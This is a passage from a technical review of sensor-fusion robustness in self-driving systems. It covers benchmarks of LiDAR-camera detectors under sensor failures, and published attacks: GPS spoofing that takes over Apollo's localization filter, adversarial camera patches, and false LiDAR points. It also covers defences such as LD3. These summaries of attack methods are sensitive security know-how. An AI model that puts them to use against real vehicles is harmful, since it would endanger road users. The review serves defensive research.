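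Real networks are far more complicated, but researchers have described both parts of this problem. In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) showed that even a linear fusion model may not withstand noise in one source. In the example, every pair of weights with 3a + b = 1 fits the clean data perfectly, so training on clean data does not favor a robust pair. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed that such networks learn greedily, tending to rely on one modality and leave the others undertrained.

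### A test based on the surviving sensor

Kaicheng Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, built one of the first systematic tests for these detectors. They simulated seven faults seen in real vehicles. The LiDAR may cover only part of the surroundings, or get no reflections from certain objects, such as a black car in the rain. Camera images may be missing, or mud may cover the lens. Vibration may move a camera out of alignment. Either sensor may also get stuck and keep delivering an old frame.

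Yu and colleagues also proposed a standard that if one sensor fails, a fusion detector should do no worse than a detector that uses only the surviving sensor. If it does worse, they argued, engineers should instead use late fusion, which merges the finished detections of two separate networks.

Without any LiDAR points, all three fusion detectors in the study (PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion) scored 0, while the camera-only detector DETR3D scored 34.9. TransFusion had scored 66.9 with both sensors.

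The subtler LiDAR faults also greatly reduced accuracy. When objects lost LiDAR points at random, TransFusion's score fell by about half, to 34.6, although the objects were still visible in the images. When half of the LiDAR frames were stuck, it fell to 33.4. The score fell linearly as the share of stuck frames grew, which suggests that the detector got almost nothing useful from those frames. A stuck frame looks like a normal scan, but if it is half a second old, a car moving at 10 metres per second is already 5 metres from where the scan shows it, outside even the loosest limit for a correct detection.

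Camera faults affected TransFusion much less, and it still scored 64.4 with only the front camera working. Yu and colleagues suspect that this is because it made little use of its cameras. MVX-Net, which depends on them more, fell from 61.0 to 17.5 in the same test, far below the 56.8 of CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR. A fusion detector can therefore depend too heavily on either sensor.

Training on the simulated faults raised MVX-Net's average score under camera faults from 44.3 to 49.1, but its average under LiDAR faults fell from 26.4 to 24.6.

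### The same test on newer detectors

Four years later, *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* compared a larger group of detectors, none designed for missing sensors. The table shows a selection. In the fifth column, the LiDAR covers only the 120 degrees in front of the car.

| Detector | Sensors | No fault | Without LiDAR | LiDAR limited to 120° | Without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
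| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 56.3 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 56.3 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Both | 66.9 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-AD | Both | 68.1 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 57.3 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.8 | 0.1 | 20.1 | 61.1 |
| UniTR | Both | 70.2 | 0.1 | 21.7 | 62.4 |
| SparseFusion | Both | 70.9 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 57.8 |

Higher accuracy on clean data did not protect detectors against losing the LiDAR. When the LiDAR covered only a third of the full circle, BEVFusion-MIT kept about 30% of its score, roughly what it would get if it detected objects only where it still had LiDAR points.

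Other groups measured nearly the same scores for BEVFusion-MIT, including the collapse without LiDAR. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* reports 0.2 without LiDAR and 58.8 without cameras. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.1 without LiDAR and 56.4 without cameras.

Scores for partial faults are less consistent. When objects lose LiDAR points, BEVFusion-MIT scores 34.3 in one of these comparisons and 63.2 in another. Yu and colleagues describe this fault both as deleting the points inside an object's box with a probability of 50% and as a 50% chance of deleting all of an object's points. Deleting each point with a probability of 50% would leave every object with about half its points, whereas deleting all the points of half the objects would make those objects invisible to the LiDAR. The two groups may have simulated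 different faults under the same name.

Without cameras, BEVFusion-MIT scores 56.2, almost equal to CenterPoint's 56.3, but CenterPoint is not the best LiDAR-only detector. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) lists TransFusion-L, the LiDAR-only version of TransFusion, at 65.1. Compared with TransFusion-L, every fusion detector in the table also fails the surviving-sensor test when the cameras are lost, though by a much smaller margin than when the LiDAR is lost.

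Like Lawrence's shared filter, these detectors are most vulnerable to a fault in the sensor they rely on most, which is the LiDAR. But their vulnerability has a different cause, which is that they never learned to work from images alone.

### Simulated weather

Bad weather degrades sensors without disabling them, and merging features usually helped in these conditions. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* covers five kinds of weather or lighting, each at five levels of severity. In the thickest fog, DETR3D scored 17.1 with cameras alone and CenterPoint scored 34.7 with LiDAR alone, while BEVFusion-MIT scored 50.0 with both. In the darkest night setting, DETR3D fell to 2.0, but BEVFusion-MIT still scored 62.1. BEVFusion-MIT beat CenterPoint in 22 of the 25 settings.

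The three exceptions were the three heaviest levels of snow. At level 4, CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, scored 11.9, and DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 0.0. Seven fusion detectors scored between 6.4 and 7.6, so adding useless images to LiDAR gave worse results than CenterPoint got without images. This fits the idea that bad features contaminate good ones, but it is weak evidence that one faulty sensor can cause a cascade, because the simulated snow also degraded the LiDAR data by deleting points, shifting others and adding false ones. The result also depends on how the snow is simulated. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, simulated snow lowered BEVFusion's score only from 68.5 to 62.8, still above CenterPoint's 55.9.

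### Training with a missing sensor

The obvious remedy is modality dropout, in which engineers blank out one sensor in randomly chosen training examples so that the network must learn to use the other alone. A common mixture keeps both sensors in half of the examples and blanks the LiDAR in a quarter and the cameras in a quarter.

For BEVFusion-MIT, dropout by itself was a poor trade-off. It raised the score without LiDAR from 0.0 to 12.1, but lowered the score with both sensors from 66.9 to 56.1 and the score without cameras from 56.2 to 44.1.

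The small model from earlier shows one possible reason. After dropout, the detector should output 1 from the LiDAR alone, from the camera alone, and from both together. If the network simply adds the two contributions, no pair of weights can do all three. For the mixture above, the best compromise is for each sensor to contribute 0.6. The output is then 0.6 with one sensor and 1.2 with both, so the camera has become useful, but the output on clean data is too high by 0.2.

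Averaging the contributions instead of adding them removes this conflict. Each sensor can learn to contribute 1, because the average of 1 and 1 is still 1 and a lone sensor's contribution is used unchanged. Essl and colleagues tried this in SB-BEVFusion, a modified BEVFusion-MIT. It averages the camera and LiDAR features when both sensors work and passes on the remaining sensor's features when one is missing. They trained it with both sensors, with only the camera, and with only the LiDAR.

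| Sensors available | BEVFusion-MIT | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.9 | 67.4 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 |
| LiDAR only | 56.4 | 64.5 |

Clean accuracy did not fall, so dropout does not necessarily lower it by ten points. The camera-only score was still well below DETR3D's 34.3. Essl and colleagues left the networks that extract image and LiDAR features unchanged and trained only the later layers. That may have limited the improvement, because the image network was originally trained in a system with LiDAR.

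UniBEV builds the camera grid and the LiDAR grid in the same way. For each cell, it looks up relevant features in the images and in the LiDAR data, then combines the two grids with weights that it learns for each type of feature. It scores about 35 without LiDAR, as good as DETR3D, and 58 without cameras. But with both sensors it scores about 64, three to four points less than ordinary BEVFusion detectors.

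CMT trains its object queries with dropout. In the MoME comparison it scores 70.3 with both sensors and 38.3 without LiDAR, more than BEVFusion-MIT in both cases. However, when Li, Ma and Li (2026) ran the published CMT weights on cameras alone in *ModalPatch*, the score was 0.3, which they attribute to the detector's strong reliance on LiDAR. A difference in training between the two sets of weights could explain the gap. If so, a detector's architecture is a poor guide to whether a particular trained copy can survive a fault.

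### Choosing between separate decoders

MoME has three decoders, the parts of the network that turn object queries into detections. One uses only camera features, one only LiDAR features, and one both. For each query, a small router uses the camera and LiDAR features near the object's expected position to select a decoder. A faulty LiDAR can therefore affect the detection of some objects without affecting others.

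MoME's decoders are trained first, with both sensors working. They are then frozen, and the router is trained on examples with one sensor blanked, where the right decoder is known. MoME scores 71.2 with both sensors, 42.5 without LiDAR and 63.6 without cameras. Each query passes through only one decoder, so a frame takes 274 milliseconds, compared with 270 for the single decoder MoME builds on.

When the LiDAR input is lost, MoME's router sends 92% of the queries to the camera decoder. When the LiDAR covers only 120 degrees, the router sends 62% to the camera decoder and 38% to the decoder that uses both sensors. MoME scores 50.6 in the 120-degree test, more than twice BEVFusion-MIT's score.

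A simpler version of MoME is the closest these benchmarks come to measuring late fusion. It has no router, so all three decoders process every query and the system keeps the result with the highest confidence. With both sensors working, this version scored 33.4. The decoders had learned their confidence scales separately, so the system could choose a worse detection from an overconfident decoder. Its average score under faults was about 37.7, higher than without a fault, probably because a sensor failure sometimes removed a bad option. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller loss in a similar experiment. Their detector scored 70.7 with a single fused branch and 52.4 with three branches and no router.

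These results show how hard the final merging step can be, but they are not a fair test of late fusion in general. A real late-fusion system merges lists of objects with a method designed for the task, and its designers can calibrate the confidence scores first. Yu and colleagues recommended late fusion for its robustness without measuring it. They also noted that it requires three separate modules and that engineers usually cannot train the merging step together with the detectors.

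### Adding a camera path that does not need LiDAR

Grace-BEV, the system proposed in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, adds a fallback to detectors like BEVFusion. It places the image features on the grid twice. One path uses LiDAR to guide the placement, and the other uses only the images. A router then mixes the results:

image features = α × LiDAR-guided features + (1 − α) × camera-only features

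The router computes α, a number between 0 and 1, from the average and maximum values of the LiDAR features. A gate then takes the mixed image features and the LiDAR features as input and gives each element a weight between 0 and 1 before merging them. The gate can therefore suppress bad LiDAR features in one part of the grid and keep good ones elsewhere.

Training has three phases. The camera-only path starts from an existing camera-only detector and trains without LiDAR. The designers then freeze the feature networks and train the router and gate with modality dropout. Finally, they train everything together with a learning rate a hundred times smaller. Tests on BEVFusion-MIT show what each part adds to dropout:

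| Added to dropout | No fault | Without LiDAR | Without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Gate | 67.5 | 15.5 | 57.8 |
| Router | 67.2 | 28.5 | 56.0 |
| Router and gate | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

The gate alone restored the accuracy lost to dropout, but it barely improved accuracy without LiDAR. Most of that improvement came with the router. Without LiDAR, the complete system scores 32.8, almost the same as the 32.6 its camera-only detector scores by itself, so it passes the surviving-sensor test against its own camera path. With both sensors, it scores 68.3, compared with 66.9 for the original detector. The changes add 1.2 million parameters to the original 40.8 million and about 0.05 milliseconds per frame.

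Another test helps locate the source of the collapse. Without LiDAR, the finished system scored 31.6 when the researchers restricted it to the camera-only path and 0.0 when they restricted it to the LiDAR-guided path. The merged grid lacked LiDAR features in both cases, so most of the damage in this network came from losing the guidance that places the image features, and the separate camera-only path prevented that damage.

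A spare camera path helps only if the detector is trained to use it. When the designers never blanked the LiDAR during the dropout phases, Grace-BEV scored 67.8 with both sensors but 5.2 without LiDAR. Two other changes to the training also lowered the score without LiDAR. It fell to 17.6 when the camera path started from scratch instead of from an existing detector, and to 2.1 when the first phase was skipped. The version that skipped the first phase scored only 23.4 even with both sensors, so it was probably just poorly trained.

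Grace-BEV also improved all three detectors in every weather setting, by 1 to 7 points. In level 4 snow they scored between 12.1 and 12.8, slightly more than CenterPoint, so the useless images no longer made them worse than LiDAR alone.

### Robust detectors in 2026

*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that weights the two sensors separately in each grid cell. The weights depend on factors such as the density of LiDAR points and the network's estimate of its uncertainty. The detector also uses the previous few frames and is trained with dropout. It keeps 67.3% of its score without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras, which gives the scores in the last row of this table. The first two rows show single-sensor detectors for comparison.

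| Detector | No fault | Without LiDAR | Without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 41.7 | 41.7 | – |
| TransFusion-L (LiDAR only) | 65.1 | – | 65.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |
| Grace-BEV on BEVFusion-AD | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 50.4 | 63.8 |

The scores come from several research groups that used different image networks and training, so small differences mean little. Still, detectors that merge features can now keep working when the LiDAR fails. In that case, MambaFusion scores well above the camera-only BEVFormer, and MoME scores about the same as BEVFormer. Without cameras, the best of these detectors roughly match the LiDAR-only TransFusion-L.

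Based on the first two rows, a late-fusion system that combined BEVFormer and TransFusion-L, and accepted objects even if only one of them reported them, should score about 42 without LiDAR and 65 without cameras. The better fusion detectors now match or approach those scores without running two complete detectors. However, late fusion's robustness does not depend on whether training included the right fault. This comparison does not include late fusion's accuracy with both sensors working.

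The newest of these systems is SARFusion, from September 2026. It has three branches, like MoME, but its router also uses an overall description of the scene, learned from text about the weather and time of day. When Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy in simulated weather, SARFusion scored 71.1 in clear conditions and 69.2 in fog, whereas BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 54.1. They reported a 7.8-point lead in fog over the best competitor, but their comparison did not include MoME, which scored 67.9 in its own fog test.

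### Missing data and wrong data

Most of the large improvements are for sensors that go blank rather than for silent faults. Several remedies depend on a simple check of whether any data arrived. SB-BEVFusion, for example, can pass on one sensor's data alone only after the other sensor has been identified as missing.

Essl and colleagues also tested faults in which both sensors still deliver data. They used the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in the position, size, orientation and speed of each detection. With the cameras gone, SB-BEVFusion scored 69.6, 16 points higher than the original BEVFusion-MIT at 53.6. With the worst time lag between the sensors, SB-BEVFusion scored 47.1, only 0.3 points higher than the original at 46.8.

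ModalPatch has a similar limit because it replaces only missing data. This add-on stores the features of the last six frames and uses them to predict what a missing sensor would have delivered. When each sensor dropped out at random in 30% of the frames, ModalPatch raised BEVFusion's score from 43.3 to 50.6 and CMT's from 42.9 to 58.8. It can also fill in moments when both sensors are missing. But if a LiDAR delivers a wrong scan, ModalPatch uses it unchanged and stores it in the memory from which it makes later predictions. A Kalman filter has a similar problem when its prediction already contains the fault.

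MoME's router has a related problem because it was trained on blanked sensors. In fog, it still sent 99% of the queries to the decoder that uses both sensors, and it sent 90% there when objects lost LiDAR points. MoME's accuracy held up well in both tests, so the fused decoder may have been the right choice. But these results give little evidence that the router would detect a faulty LiDAR whose scan is dense and plausible but wrong.

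Narayanan and colleagues report results for such a fault. Detectors usually combine several LiDAR scans and correct each one for the car's movement between scans. If the estimate of that movement is wrong, many points in the combined scan are in the wrong place.

| Detector | Sensors | No fault | Wrong motion correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.3 | 11.0 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.4 | 9.0 |
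| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 27.6 |
| RoboFusion | Both | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| MambaFusion | Both | 74.9 | 51.0 |

The cameras worked normally in this test, and BEVFormer scores 41.7 with cameras alone. TransFusion and BEVFusion therefore failed the surviving-sensor test badly, and TransFusion did worse than a detector without cameras. RoboFusion passed narrowly, and MambaFusion passed clearly. MambaFusion's designers attribute its result to a module that learns to realign the features of the two sensors.

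Wrong data did much less harm in most of the other tests. Across all 20 corruption types, BEVFusion lost about 10% of its score on average, compared with 16% for CenterPoint and 47% for BEVFormer. Random noise in the LiDAR points lowered CenterPoint's score to 45.8 but BEVFusion's only to 60.6. Merging features makes a detector more robust to many ordinary faults, but the detector still fails badly on a few that distort the LiDAR's geometry.

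Misalignment between sensors is a common source of wrong data, even when every sensor works. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) covers a related task, in which a network labels every LiDAR point and separates individual objects. Sensor failures and calibration drift lowered the scores of leading fusion methods by 5 to 16 points, and fusing data from a corrupted sensor could give worse results than using one good sensor alone. Mohan's method gives image features less weight the more uncertain it estimates them to be, and it lost only 1.2 points when a sensor failed.

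Some detectors try to judge from the data whether a sensor is reliable. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, train a network to give similar codes to matching camera and LiDAR data and different codes to pairs in which one has been corrupted. The network then computes a confidence score for each sensor, which the detector uses to weight the features. A mismatch shows only that something is wrong, as in the static example with sensors A and B. To identify the faulty sensor, the network must recognise signs of the fault in that sensor's own data, and a fault that produces plausible data may leave none.

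A detector's internal weights do not always measure sensor reliability. In Grace-BEV, the average α, the weight on the LiDAR-guided path, falls from 0.81 with a healthy LiDAR to 0.49 with none, so about half of the mixture still comes from that path when the LiDAR is missing. Grace-BEV describes α as a setting that improves detection, not as a calibrated estimate of the sensor's reliability. A planner could not use it as a fault alarm without further work.

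The wrong data in these benchmarks come from fixed procedures or random noise, but an attacker can search for the inputs that do the most harm, such as adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to mislead a network.

The benchmarks also evaluate only the list of detected objects. An average score of 33 instead of 67 could mean that a car misses distant barriers or that it misses a pedestrian directly ahead. The score does not show whether the detector reports lower confidence after a fault, or how the car would then drive.

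## Experiments in which an attacker controls one sensor

Experiments that delete scans or add random noise show how a typical sensor fault affects a system. An attacker instead looks for the error that does the most damage, chooses when to introduce it and keeps it small enough to pass the system's checks. Attack experiments therefore show the worst case, but are little help in estimating how often an accidental fault would cause the same damage.

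The best-known attack on state estimation is spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates navigation satellites so that a healthy receiver computes a false position. The false signals have the correct format, and according to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025), modern receivers have difficulty detecting the small differences in timing, strength and direction. The vast majority of receivers also cannot authenticate the signals. Spoofing also happens outside the laboratory. The *FusionRipper* project page, by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, cites an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ship systems in Russia. The experiments on cars described below mostly added false positions to recorded or simulated data, because transmitting false signals raises legal and safety problems.

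### How Apollo combines its sensors

Much of this research targets Apollo, the self-driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes how Apollo finds its position. A GNSS module uses a reference station to compute a position that can be accurate to a few centimetres. A LiDAR module compares the laser scan with a stored map of the road's brightness and height, and outputs a position and heading. A Kalman filter then combines the two finished positions with the inertial data. Wan and colleagues write that the system "only loosely couples the sensor observations" and that they plan to couple them tightly later.

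The filter also corrects the inertial system, and the inertial prediction then goes back to both modules. The GNSS module uses it to narrow the possible solutions, and the LiDAR module uses it to decide which part of the map to search. In the terms of the earlier table, Apollo is a loosely coupled, closed-loop design.

GNSS adds little accuracy while the LiDAR works well. On ordinary roads, the typical horizontal error was 5.4 centimetres with GNSS and 7.5 without it. On roads with weak satellite signals, it was 7.3 centimetres with GNSS and 7.0 without. But GNSS helps when the road has changed since Baidu mapped it. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, the LiDAR module gave a poor position because its map was out of date, but GNSS kept the combined estimate accurate. Leaving out GNSS would prevent spoofing but also remove that protection.

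### The take-over effect

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested whether false GPS positions could push Apollo out of its lane. A sideways error of about 90 centimetres would take the car off the road, and one of 2.4 metres would put it in the oncoming lane. They first looked for the largest error an attacker could cause. In 71% of these attacks, even the largest error stayed under 50 centimetres, so the fusion usually contained the fault.

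In the few best-case attacks that moved the estimate by more than 2 metres, the error grew exponentially. The false GPS positions came to dominate the filter, which eventually rejected its other inputs. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It appeared only when the filter's position estimate was relatively uncertain because of sensor noise and inaccuracies in the algorithms.

A simplified example shows why confidence matters. Suppose the LiDAR position normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the GNSS position 0.3 metres. If GNSS is wrong by 1 metre, the two positions differ by 3.2 times the expected amount, and an innovation test can reject the GNSS reading. But if the LiDAR has little to match against its map and its standard deviation rises to 0.6 metres, the same 1-metre difference is only 1.5 times the expected amount. The GNSS reading then passes the test,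 receives 80% of the weight and moves the estimate by 0.8 metres.

When the LiDAR becomes precise again, its position differs from the shifted estimate by 0.8 metres, which is 2.8 times the expected amount. The filter rejects the working LiDAR and keeps the false GNSS position, which now differs from the estimate by only 0.2 metres. With the LiDAR excluded, nothing corrects the estimate if the GNSS error continues to grow.

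An attacker cannot predict when the filter's estimate will be uncertain, but can wait until it is. Using six recorded drives, Shen and colleagues tested an attack that exploits these periods as they arise. With the most effective settings for each drive and up to two minutes per attempt, the attack reached the off-road goal in at least 97% of attempts and the wrong-way goal in at least 91.3%. Successful attempts took under 35 seconds on average. When the researchers had to choose the settings beforehand, the average success rates were 84.2% for the off-road goal and 80.7% for the wrong-way goal.

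The *FusionRipper* page reports that two other fusion systems based on Kalman filters were also vulnerable. In a driving simulator running the complete Apollo software, the attack made the car hit a road barrier in one run and a stop sign in another. The simulated car drove at only 1 metre per second, and Shen and colleagues did not test the attack on a real vehicle.

### A cascade without tight coupling

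The take-over effect is a full example of premise 3. Yet Apollo fuses positions that have already been computed, so it is loosely coupled by the usual definition. The cascade occurred because both positions enter one filter, which compares each new position with a prediction that already incorporates the earlier ones. Tightly coupled systems share this feature, but engineers can also build it into a loosely coupled system, as Baidu did.

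Premise 4 does not hold in the way the argument expects either. Apollo's LiDAR module still computes its own position after the filter starts to reject it. That position is useful only if another part of the system compares it with the fused estimate and can act on the difference. Feedback may eventually corrupt that position too, because the module searches only a limited area around the predicted position. Wan and colleagues note that a larger search area makes recovery more likely if the filter drifts away, but takes more computation.

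Tight coupling would not automatically prevent a take-over. A tightly coupled filter can reject a single reflected satellite range because it is inconsistent with the others, but a spoofer that imitates all the satellites can make their ranges agree. The filter must then use its other sensors to detect the error. According to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, researchers have designed slowly changing false signals specifically to escape detection by tightly coupled GNSS-inertial systems.

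Raw measurements may still make spoofing easier to detect. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) proposes comparing the inertial sensor's readings with the phase of the satellite signal's carrier wave, which reveals very small movements. Bumps in the road cause such movements, and a spoofer would struggle to track and copy them in real time. An earlier test that used finished positions in a loosely coupled filter took 15 seconds to detect a false position moving away at 5 metres per second, by which time the error would have reached 75 metres. How a tightly coupled version of Apollo would perform under Shen and colleagues' attack is still unknown.

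### How acceleration and speed weaken the filter

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Ghost Navigator* that the car's own motion considerably influences the take-over effect, although earlier analyses had concluded that it had little influence. They built a simulated filter similar to Apollo's, fed it data without sensor noise and varied only the motion. The harder the car accelerated, the more weight the filter gave GPS.

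The likely reason is that an inertial system needs the car's heading to convert measured acceleration into movement. If the heading is wrong by 1 degree while the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the system calculates a false sideways acceleration of about 0.035 metres per second squared. After 5 seconds, this produces a sideways position error of 0.44 metres. The filter allows for such errors by giving its prediction less weight and GPS more. *SSD* (2025) reports a similar effect in drones, whose inertial navigation becomes much more uncertain when their motion changes.

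In the simulated filter, a fixed GPS error also caused larger deviations at higher speeds and accelerations. This pattern depended on the filter's use of GPS velocity, without which the deviation was the same at every acceleration. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues added false positions to recordings from a real car driving at 0.5 to 4.5 metres per second, Apollo's deviation also grew with speed.

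They then compared an attack timed to the car's motion with the 2020 attack, using the same Apollo recordings and deliberately adding large inaccuracies to the false positions. The new attack reached the off-road goal in 82% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for the old one, and the wrong-way goal in 73.5%, compared with 45.5%. The old attack did worse than in its original evaluation, probably in part because of the added inaccuracies. Even so, vulnerable moments are more predictable than Shen and colleagues' results suggested, because cars accelerate at every junction.

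The new study also tested a real vehicle running Apollo at 1 to 4 metres per second. False positions added in software made it strike the curb on a straight stretch and in a turn. The planner and controller therefore acted on the corrupted estimate, as premise 5 requires, but the test was too slow to show what would happen in normal traffic.

*Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation* (2025) describes another GPS attack that passes the chi-square innovation test and makes the car leave the road.

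### Camera patches against detectors with a working LiDAR

To fool a detector that merges features, an attacker only has to find an image disturbance that survives the merging. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, explain why some of it can. Each merged feature is a weighted sum of camera and LiDAR features, so a change in a camera feature alters the merged feature by that change times its weight:

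new merged feature = old merged feature + weight × change in camera feature

This is the neural version of premise 1. The LiDAR features remain correct, but later layers receive only the sum.

Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors and one camera-only detector with adversarial patches, leaving the LiDAR data untouched. In one test, they put the patch on the back of a vehicle and tried to hide that vehicle. In the other, they put it on the road and tried to hide everything nearby. The score in the second and third columns is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the target is there. Cheng and colleagues counted a detection only if the score was at least 0.3.

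| Detector | Target's score, no patch | Target's score, patch on target | Scene mAP, no patch | Scene mAP, patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 88.6 | 55.3 |
| BEVFusion-AD | 0.712 | 0.168 | 82.4 | 35.3 |
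| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 51.9 | 51.4 |

The patch on the target worked against every detector. Across the six fusion detectors, the average score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, although the LiDAR still measured the vehicle normally. Accuracy for the other objects in the scene hardly changed. The camera-only detector lost slightly more of its score than any fusion detector. The LiDAR therefore provided some protection, but not enough to keep the target's score above the threshold.

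In the benchmarks, losing the cameras did much less harm than losing the LiDAR, and TransFusion lost little accuracy without cameras. Yet a camera that supplied the wrong image made even TransFusion miss a vehicle that was visible in its LiDAR data. Random disturbances did not reveal this weakness either. When Cheng and colleagues replaced pixels or LiDAR points with random values, the LiDAR noise did considerably more damage.

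These tests made the strong assumption that the attacker knew everything about the detector. Cheng and colleagues also tried a printed patch outdoors. They photographed three people beside it and replaced camera images in the dataset with these photographs, keeping the original LiDAR data. The people's average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The researchers did not test a complete driving system. The patch on the road stopped working when it was only a few metres further from the car.

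### Why some disturbances spread across the scene

Only the two BEVFusion detectors lost accuracy across the scene when the patch was on the road. BEVFusion-AD, which Cheng and colleagues call BEVFusion-PKU, lost 57% of its mAP, and its average precision for pedestrians fell from 99.0 to 24.2. To find out why, the researchers mapped which parts of an image could most influence the detections. For the other fusion detectors, these were mainly the objects themselves, so the researchers call those detectors object-sensitive. They call the BEVFusion detectors globally sensitive because the road and walls could also have a large influence.

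Both BEVFusion detectors join camera and LiDAR features on a shared grid, and both process images with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image to one another. Either design choice could explain why their sensitive areas extend beyond objects. Most of the object-sensitive detectors use ResNet, an older type of network that builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet but kept its fusion method, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects.

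In these detectors, a disturbance therefore seems to spread mainly inside the image network, before the camera and LiDAR features are merged. Merging lets the disturbance affect the final detections, but the image network largely determines how many objects it affects. The evidence is limited to one retrained detector and a comparison of its sensitivity maps, but it suggests that designers could limit the damage from a patch on the road without separating the sensors. This would not protect a vehicle that carries the patch.

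### LiDAR attacks and the case for late fusion

Late fusion should limit a camera attack, because the LiDAR detector never receives the disturbed image features. Cheng and colleagues accept this reasoning but did not test it. They point out that the result would depend on how much weight the merging step gives each sensor, and that even a system that detected a disagreement might not be able to identify which sensor was wrong.

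*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested the effect of false LiDAR points on three LiDAR-only designs and five fusion models. Some of the fusion models merged features, while others used a form of late fusion, combining the sensors' results when tracking objects. The same kind of attack compromised every class of system, and the attacker did not need to know how any of them worked.

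The attack places a small number of false points in line with a real object, as seen from the car. The camera image then shows an object in the direction where the LiDAR reports one. Cameras judge distance poorly, so even a separate camera channel gives no clear sign that the LiDAR's distance is wrong. Cheng and colleagues offer another explanation for the attack's success against Apollo's late fusion, which is that Apollo gives LiDAR detections more weight.

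*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared two detectors that merge sensor data at different points in the network. The early-fusion detector combined the image and LiDAR depth data at the input. The "late" detector extracted features from each separately and joined them near the output. This second detector is still tightly coupled in the sense used here, since neither sensor produces its own list of objects.

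The early version resisted attacks on the whole image much better, and the two versions were almost equally robust to the other attacks. Both were usually more robust than detectors with only one sensor. The experiment found no sign that merging the data sooner makes a detector more fragile, contrary to what one would expect from the argument against tight coupling. However, it covered only detection in flat images, with 202 test frames from the Waymo driving dataset. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) is less encouraging about fusion in general. In its tests on one detector, a second sensor gave only limited defence against image attacks.

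### Defences

The usual defence for neural detectors is adversarial training, which adds attacked data to the training examples. Wang and colleagues found that it can do harm when several sensors share a network. Training an early-fusion detector against attacks on the whole image lowered its mAP on clean data from 36.1 to 20.0 and made it less robust to most image attacks. Training against attacks on one sensor could also make the detector more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Attacking both sensors during training reduced these problems but improved robustness only slightly.

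For vehicle localization, a check from outside the filter has produced much better results. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, use a camera that detects lane markings. Their system, LD3, calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position and a map, and once from the camera. It then adds up the disagreement over time:

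running total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + size of disagreement − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.4 metres, for example, an ordinary disagreement of 0.3 metres leaves the total at zero. A persistent disagreement of 0.6 metres adds the excess 0.2 metres to the total each time, so the total reaches 2 metres after ten comparisons. The check can therefore detect an error that would look harmless in any single comparison. Because the camera's result does not pass through the attacked filter, the take-over effect cannot make it agree with the false position.

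LD3 detected all the attacks in 562 recorded traces without a false alarm, and on average it did so before the car was half a metre off course. A competing method that checked positions against a model of the car's motion did only slightly better than guessing. The tests used the 2020 attack, which was not adapted to evade LD3. LD3 also needs visible lane markings, but only 15 of the 1,813 attacks examined from the earlier study had succeeded where there were none.

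After an alarm, LD3 has two conflicting positions and no third source to show which is right. It therefore stops the car in its lane, which requires an accurate position for only a few seconds. While the car brakes, LD3 gives less weight to whichever source places the car further from the lane centre, because that source would cause the sharper steering correction. This limits the harm even if the attacker has manipulated the lane camera instead.

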